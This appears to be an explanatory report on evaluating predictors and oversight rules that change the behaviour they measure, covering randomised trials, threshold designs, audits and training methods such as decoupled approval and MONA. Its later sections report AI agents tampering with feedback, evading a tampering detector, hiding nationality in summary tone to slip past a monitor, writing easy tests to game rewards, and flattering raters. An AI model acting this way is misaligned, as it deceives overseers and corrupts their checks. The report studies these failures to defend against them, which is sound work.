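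Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with the records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, the records of 1,816 of them (3%) had changed in at least one respect. The researchers treat these changes as reactions to a predictor and calculate with 95% confidence that the predictor's loss would be at most 0.3 higher on the wider population than on the sample. Only 0.01 of this comes from the limited sample size, and the other 0.29 comes from the 3% whose records changed. The limit is loose, since predicting 50% for everyone would produce a loss of only 0.69. A larger sample would hardly tighten it unless the share of people who react also fell.

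In the worst case, the people in the trial behave as predicted and everyone else does the opposite. Something like this could happen if a company tested a misuse classifier on cooperative volunteers and then applied it to attackers. Rodemann and colleagues find that the original predictor, trained before anyone reacted, has the tightest guarantee. They suggest using data from later rounds to estimate how many people react rather than to replace that predictor.

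### Retraining without the rejected cases

Most of this theory assumes that the developer sees an outcome for every case, but when an intervention creates selective labels, the developer sees outcomes for only some cases. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that these missing outcomes can make retraining fail even if nobody reacts to the predictor.

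In their example, every loan applicant would repay. 90% have the feature x = −1 and the other 10% have x = +1. The lender's model has a single parameter θ, which cannot be negative, and accepts an applicant if θx is at least 0. If the lender could train on outcomes for everyone, it would get θ = 0 and accept all applicants. But if it starts with any positive θ, it accepts only the 10% with x = +1. All of them repay, so retraining pushes θ as high as it can go. The lender then keeps rejecting 90% of good applicants and can't see the mistake in its repayment records. A company that retrained a classifier only on the users it had allowed to stay could get stuck in the same way.

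Valdrighi and colleagues propose retraining with known outcomes for accepted cases and a pessimistic estimate for rejected ones, based on upper and lower limits on each rejected case's probability of a good outcome. They prove that if retraining with full information would converge to a stable predictor, their method stays within a fixed distance of that predictor, and that narrower limits reduce the distance. In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, their method came closer to that predictor than the alternatives they tried, including retraining on accepted applicants alone.

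To narrow the limits, the lender has to know how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants. The researchers took this number as given in the main experiments, because no lender could learn it from accepted applicants alone. In a further experiment, they estimated it by accepting a small number of applicants at random.

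## Oversight designs that withstand their own effects

Valdrighi and colleagues accepted a few loan applicants at random, which let them learn about people the lender's model would otherwise have rejected. AI companies can similarly randomize some decisions to measure the effects of their decision rules, even after users and models have reacted to those rules. They can also limit these reactions by changing how feedback reaches a model during training.

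### Randomising a decision rule

To compare a new decision rule with an old one, a company can assign each user to one of them at random. If Y(g) is what would happen to a user under the old rule and Y(g′) what would happen under the new one, the difference in average outcomes between the two groups estimates

E[Y(g′)] − E[Y(g)].

This is the whole effect of changing the rule, including the effect on people the company never flags, who may hear about the rule and change their behaviour. Suppose each rule covers 500,000 users, and the company later finds 900 cases of serious misuse under the old rule and 780 under the new one. The new rule seems to have prevented 120 cases, with a standard error of about 41.

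The estimate is right only if one user's outcome does not depend on which rule applies to others. Attackers with several accounts violate this assumption. Suppose each group would have 500 attacks under the old rule. The new rule stops 100 attacks in its group, but 60 of those attackers succeed through another account under the old rule. The company then counts 400 attacks in one group and 560 in the other, a difference of 160, although the new rule would stop only 100 per group if it applied to everyone. Assigning whole countries or organisations to a rule reduces this error but leaves far fewer units to compare.

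The ethical drawback is that half of the users get the worse rule. This is easiest to defend when nobody knows which rule is worse.

A company can also keep its rule and withhold the action from a random share of flagged cases. This estimates the average effect of acting on the cases the rule selects, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | flagged]. Suppose a company flags 10,000 users for a warning and leaves 1,000 of them unwarned. If 8% of the unwarned users and 6% of the warned users go on to do harm, the estimated reduction in risk is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9. Warning the other 1,000 users would have prevented about 20 harms. Withholding half of the warnings would cut the standard error to 0.5 points, but about 100 preventable harms would occur.

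This experiment does not measure deterrence, because the unwarned users are subject to the same rule as everyone else. It also cannot be used in the most serious cases, since no company should ignore a credible threat of murder to learn what happens. In those cases, a company could still randomise between two responses that experts consider equally good, and learn which works better while responding to every threat.

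### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to compare pupils on either side of a threshold in Wisconsin. This design estimates the effect of acting on cases near the threshold, and it doesn't require withholding action from any case the rule would have selected.

Often the threshold changes how likely an intervention is without fully deciding it. For example, software might remove most comments that score above the threshold, while human moderators remove some of those below. Researchers then use a "fuzzy" version of the design, which divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the share of cases that receive the intervention. Suppose a platform removes 20% of comments just below the threshold and 70% of those just above. If 10% of the commenters just below and 9% of those just above break the rules again, removal lowers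 the rate of repeat violations by 1/0.5 = 2 percentage points among commenters for whom the threshold determined whether their comment was removed.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) applies this design to a system in use at Facebook, with data on 412 million comments by 1.3 million users. One analysis follows the discussions in which the system acted on a comment, and another follows the people who wrote those comments. The conclusion is that automatic enforcement made people follow the rules more, which no test of the classifier's accuracy could have established.

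The design assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold and that people cannot fine-tune their scores. A chatbot user who rewords a blocked request until it passes will end up just below the threshold, so the cases on that side will include unusually determined people. An unexpected cluster of scores just under the threshold suggests this has happened. Even a sound estimate applies only near the threshold. If a company bans accounts that score above 0.8, the comparison estimates the effect of bans at 0.8, which could be quite different from the effect at 0.99.

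### When people act on the scores

Many predictors give a score to a person who makes the final decision, such as a judge or a safety reviewer. Researchers usually test such a predictor by showing its score for some randomly chosen cases and hiding it for the rest. These trials assume that the decision in one case does not depend on whether the decision-maker saw scores in other cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail, because people may change how they use the scores as they gain experience with them.

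The main example is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where one judge saw risk scores only for defendants with even case numbers. A judge who tries to treat all defendants consistently may pay little attention to a score that is missing half the time. If the county then introduced the score for everyone, the judge might rely on it much more than the trial suggested.

In the simplest version of their model, the probability that a judge follows a recommendation they would otherwise disagree with is

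J = b + a × (share of past cases with a score).

If the aid's detention rate is ρ higher than the judge's unaided rate, showing the score raises the detention rate by ρJ. Suppose b = 0.2, a = 0.6 and ρ = 10 percentage points. If the judge sees scores in half of the cases, J is 0.5 and the trial finds an effect of 5 percentage points. Showing scores in every case raises J to 0.8 and the effect to 8 points.

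A trial that shows judges half the scores could also overstate the effect of showing them all. Judges who can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings may follow a smaller share of them as the number grows. Judges may also lose trust in the scores as they see more mistakes.

Raji and Liu support their argument with proofs and with simulations that combine the Dane County data with invented judges. In the simulations, changing which judges saw the scores changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for one group of defendants. This shows how large the error could be if people behave as the model assumes, but it is not evidence that the real judge behaved that way. The researchers who ran the trial found no significant sign that cases influenced one another. But their test only reshuffled the order of cases, so it could not have detected whether the judge reacted to the overall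 share of cases with scores.

The remedy is to randomly give some decision-makers the aid for every case and others for none, but this can make the estimated effect imprecise. Suppose a company gives a classifier's scores to 20 of its 40 reviewers, and reviewers' own ban rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the estimated effect on bans would be at least 3.2 points, slightly more than the 3-point error in the example. A company with few reviewers may do better to randomise cases and accept some bias.

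Any such trial measures the aid together with the way people use it. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for unemployed people based on the programmes' estimated effects. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so the study could not show whether the recommendations were good. Schechtman and colleagues suggest randomly assigning students to advisers, which could help separate the value of an adviser's judgement from that of the software. They also suggest recording how advisers use each recommendation. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) adds that the person who receives the aid is often not the person whose outcome matters. For instance, a physician sees an alert, but the trial has to measure the patient's health.

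A fully automatic block has no decision-maker who could react in this way, although users may still react to it.

### Estimating effects without an experiment

Regulators and outside researchers usually cannot run experiments on a company's users. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) works out when they could instead estimate a platform's influence from ordinary records. This is difficult because a platform chooses its actions based on what users did before. If it always responds to a given history in the same way, the records never show two different actions after that history.

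Their model follows a user's behaviour x and the platform's action u over time:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁),

where ξ stands for outside shocks, such as a news event that changes what people watch. The goal is to learn g, the platform's effect on behaviour. Cheng and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough. Shocks must affect behaviour in two consecutive periods before the outcome, and the platform must be responsive enough for those shocks to change its actions.

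Suppose two people watched different videos last week because a news event affected what one of them watched, but they watched the same videos this week. The platform bases its recommendations partly on its previous ones, so it now recommends different videos to them. Comparing what they watch next reveals the effect of the recommendations. This comparison requires one shock to make the earlier histories differ and another to bring this week's behaviour back together. If all the relations are linear, longer records can replace the second shock.

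In a simulation of a platform that recommends items, the researchers estimated the average rating one user would give an item if the platform chose it from a particular topic. The estimate was 4.74, close to the 4.76 calculated from the simulation's own rules. The estimate was less accurate with a recommender that had stopped learning. When the researchers adjusted for the user's last three ratings instead of only the last one, some combinations of ratings and recommendations never occurred in the data.

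An outside auditor might use this method on a chatbot that becomes stricter with users after suspicious requests. But the method assumes that shocks are independent over time, and a user's lasting intention to cause harm would violate this assumption unless the auditor could observe it. That intention would lead to suspicious requests last week, restrictions this week and misuse next week, so the restrictions would look more harmful than they are. The method also requires observing behaviour after the action, so it can't be used to evaluate bans.

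### Auditing cases that nobody flagged

A random audit of unflagged cases estimates how many bad ones a predictor missed. Suppose a classifier leaves 100,000 cases unflagged, and reviewers check a random 2% of them and find 6 bad ones. Each case had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so they estimate that the 100,000 include 6 × 50 = 300 bad cases. The standard error is about 120, and a 95% interval runs from about 110 to 650. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many checks. If the reviewers had found no bad cases, they could still conclude with 95% confidence that there were fewer than about 150.

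Suppose the classifier also flagged 500 cases, and reviewers confirmed that 400 of them were bad. The classifier flagged 400 of the 406 bad cases the company knows about, so its recall appears to be 98.5%. But the 6 cases from the audit represent about 300 unflagged bad cases, which puts recall at 400/700, or 57%.

Doctors have long faced this problem. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) explains that the result of a diagnostic test can determine whether a patient gets a definitive check such as a biopsy. If doctors mostly give that check to patients who test positive, they will rarely find the cases the test missed.

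Known sampling probabilities repair the records. If reviewers check case i with probability πᵢ, the estimated number of bad cases is

Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the bad cases they find.

A bad case with a 2% chance of selection counts as 50 if selected and 0 otherwise, so it adds 1 to the total on average. Developers can use the same weighting when they retrain a predictor. If a lender accepted 2% of the applicants its model would reject and counted each of them 50 times in training, the model could learn that such applicants repay.

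The selection probabilities need not be equal. Suppose 240 of the 300 missed cases are among 10,000 with middling scores, and the other 60 are among 90,000 with low scores. Splitting the same 2,000 checks evenly between the groups would reduce the standard error of the estimated total from about 120 to 86. But every case needs some chance of selection. A model that has learned to evade the classifier may get very low scores, and if reviewers never checked cases with such scores, no weighting could correct the estimate for the ones they missed.

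Reviewers can audit blocked requests by reading them. But to find out what banned users would have done, the company has to leave open a random sample of the accounts it would otherwise ban, which carries the risks of any experiment that withholds action. If nobody recorded how past reviewers chose their cases, researchers can try to model the selection. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* does this with a series of regressions, but such methods generally require the records to contain whatever influenced the reviewers' choices.

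Reviewers' errors matter a great deal when bad cases are rare. If reviewers wrongly judge one in every 1,000 harmless cases to be bad, about 2 of the 6 findings will be false. If they recognise only 60% of bad cases, an estimate of 300 bad cases would mean the true number is 500.

Statisticians can make audits more precise by combining a model's judgements of all cases with trusted labels for a few, as Landesberg and Narayan did with their judge. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends this technique to predictors that change the data they are applied to. Its tests include a self-updating system that chooses which language model answers each request.

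An audit counts the harms a predictor missed under the current rule. To find out whether a different rule would leave less harm undetected, a company has to compare the two rules in a randomised trial and audit both groups.

### The incentive to influence an evaluator

Measurement can reveal that a model has learned to mislead its evaluators, but it does not prevent this. To identify which training methods encourage it, some researchers draw causal influence diagrams. These contain a node for each decision the model makes, a node for the reward that training maximises, and nodes for everything in between, with arrows from causes to effects. A model has a "control incentive" over a node if it could get a higher reward by controlling that node directly. This incentive can exist only if a path of arrows runs from the model's decision through the node to the reward.

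The diagram for training on human ratings includes the path

answer → rater's beliefs and mood → rating.

The path exists because people have to read an answer before they can rate it, as Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain in a series of articles on causality and AI safety. The model can therefore gain either by improving the answer or by influencing the rater, even in a single exchange. The diagram shows that training would reward such influence, but whether a model learns to influence raters also depends on its abilities and on what it tries during training.

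Giving the rater an AI assistant that points out errors makes deception harder, but the model can still gain by deceiving the rater, and now also by deceiving the assistant. The same problem arises if raters examine the model's internal workings, since the model can gain by making those workings hard to interpret.

Another idea is to penalise the model for changing people's preferences. Ward and colleagues point out that this would reward it for keeping people as they are, for example by discouraging new interests. They suggest computing the reward as if the model's decision had no effect on preferences, so that the model gets no reward for changing or preserving them. Their method requires a good causal model of how preferences change, and it would not prevent accidental effects such as echo chambers.

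### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) breaks the link between an action and the feedback on it. At each step, the policy independently chooses two actions. It carries out one, and the overseer judges the other. Training then reinforces or discourages only the action the overseer judged.

Suppose a model can either work or tamper with its feedback. The overseer's true approval is 1 for work and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 points to any score that arrives. In ordinary training, work earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the model learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, a model that tampers half the time receives an average of 6 points (1 + 5) when the overseer judges work and 5 points (0 + 5) when the overseer judges tampering. Tampering adds the same average of 5 points in both cases, so training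 favours work.

Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever tampering adds the same amount to the score of every choice the overseer might judge, but it can fail if tampering favours particular choices. For example, if the model could make the overseer add 10 points only when judging tampering, tampering would average 5 points and work would average 1.

The researchers tested the method in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push.

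| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself. The overseer's approval already accounted for an action's later consequences, so training maximised only the immediate score, and the agent gained nothing by creating chances to tamper later. It still tampered when it happened to pass the blocks. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that could not benefit from tampering. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling lowered the tampering rate from 26% to 12%.

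The detector's accuracy did not hold for an agent trained against it. In a test on a separate agent that had learned to tamper, it caught every episode of tampering. But the agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

These figures are averages of only two training runs, and the approval came from a network that had already learned the game from its true rewards. A human overseer would seldom know the value of each action so well. Decoupling would also have done little about the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because a flattering answer sways whoever rates it, even if the model sends a different answer to the user.

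### Approving plans instead of rewarding results

Longer tasks offer a model more opportunities to influence its evaluation, because an early step can make a later step easier to fake. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this with "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA trains each action only on

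rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how much the action will help later. The model can learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. In terms of influence diagrams, Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to control later states and rewards. The incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step remains.

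The first test of MONA was in programming. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and was rewarded if it passed those tests. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.9 for being correct, but the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for easy ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA counts only the 0.9 when training the model to write tests, so it doesn't push the model towards either kind. In the experiment, ordinary training produced easy tests and poor programs. The models trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

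In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training and MONA both produced summaries that almost never triggered the monitor. After ordinary training, however, the summaries described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. Swapping the nationalities made the decisions much worse, which showed that they depended on nationality. With MONA, swapping made hardly any difference, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

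The penalty may not have taught the ordinary model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone of the summary. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The approval must not depend on results. When the researchers had a fixed copy of the model complete each loan decision and used the outcome as approval, the hidden signals returned. A better forecaster could cause the same problem. If an overseer used a prediction market to set the approval, traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price. The overseer would then approve the summary because the forecast was accurate.

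MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers. It also keeps a model from learning good strategies that its overseers cannot recognise in advance, so Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the models of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. They recommended better monitoring first, and expected MONA to become useful once developers could no longer count on detecting cheating.

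### Keeping an evaluator out of training

A simpler way to keep a model from learning to satisfy an evaluator is to never train it on that evaluator's scores. Developers routinely hold back a validation set for this purpose.

In MacDermott's example of a test used only to reject models, the chance of alignment is 50%. This figure assumes that the developer throws away every failed model and starts again with an unrelated method. MacDermott acknowledges that real developers use validation scores to choose what to try next and can overfit to those scores, though he considers this much less of a problem than training on them.

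Repeated selection can still make an evaluator much less useful. Suppose the developer revises and retests each model that fails, up to ten tests in all. If the revisions never make a misaligned model aligned, but a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing each test, about 65% of misaligned models will eventually pass. Nearly all aligned models will pass too. A model that passes then has only about a 15% chance of being aligned.

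The same thing happens with grades. If 20 versions of a model are equally good and an evaluator's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. A developer who selects the top version should therefore grade it again on new cases before deciding whether to release it.

One safeguard is to use some evaluators during development and keep another for a single test at the end. MacDermott also suggests combining several detectors. With two independent tests as good as the one in his example, a model that passes both on the first attempt has a 90% chance of being aligned. If both tests make the same mistakes, the chance stays at the 50% that one test gives. Independence may be hard to achieve with similar language models, since Wong and colleagues' judges lost accuracy even when they had played no part in training.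 Developers could check for independence by training a model against one detector and measuring how much worse the others become.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it repairs | Main cost | How it fails | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised rule | Old records do not show a new rule's effect | Some people get the worse rule | Users or reviewers in one group affect the other | Courts and colleges |
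| Held-out share of flagged cases | Acting hides what would have happened | Harm to or by people left alone | Misses deterrence, and rare harms give too few cases | Student reminders |
| Threshold comparison | The same, near the threshold | Needs many cases | People adjust their scores | Facebook and Wisconsin schools |
| Outside shocks | Confounding, when nobody can experiment | Strong assumptions | Unrecorded traits that persist | Simulated recommender |
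| Random audit | Missing labels | Reviewers' time and users' privacy | Reviewers make mistakes | Medical tests face the same problem |
| Decoupled approval | Actions that corrupt their own feedback | Needs an overseer who can judge actions in advance | Tampering favours particular choices | Laboratory game |
| MONA | Early steps that make later ones easier to fake | Loses good but surprising strategies | Cheating in one step, or approval based on results | Laboratory tasks with a language model |
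| Held-out evaluator | Training that teaches evasion | Developers discard models | Repeated selection and shared mistakes | Routine for accuracy, but mostly argument for alignment |

Researchers studied Facebook's moderation system and the Dane County risk score in real use, but both systems judged people, who adapt more slowly than a model in training. AI companies can already randomise oversight rules, since OpenAI divided users between two models in much the same way when it tested the GPT-4o update. Applying decoupled approval or MONA to a commercial model would be a larger step. The language-model tasks used to test MONA had only two steps, but an agent working on a large program may take hundreds. An overseer would have to judge the value of each step without waiting to see whether the program worked.
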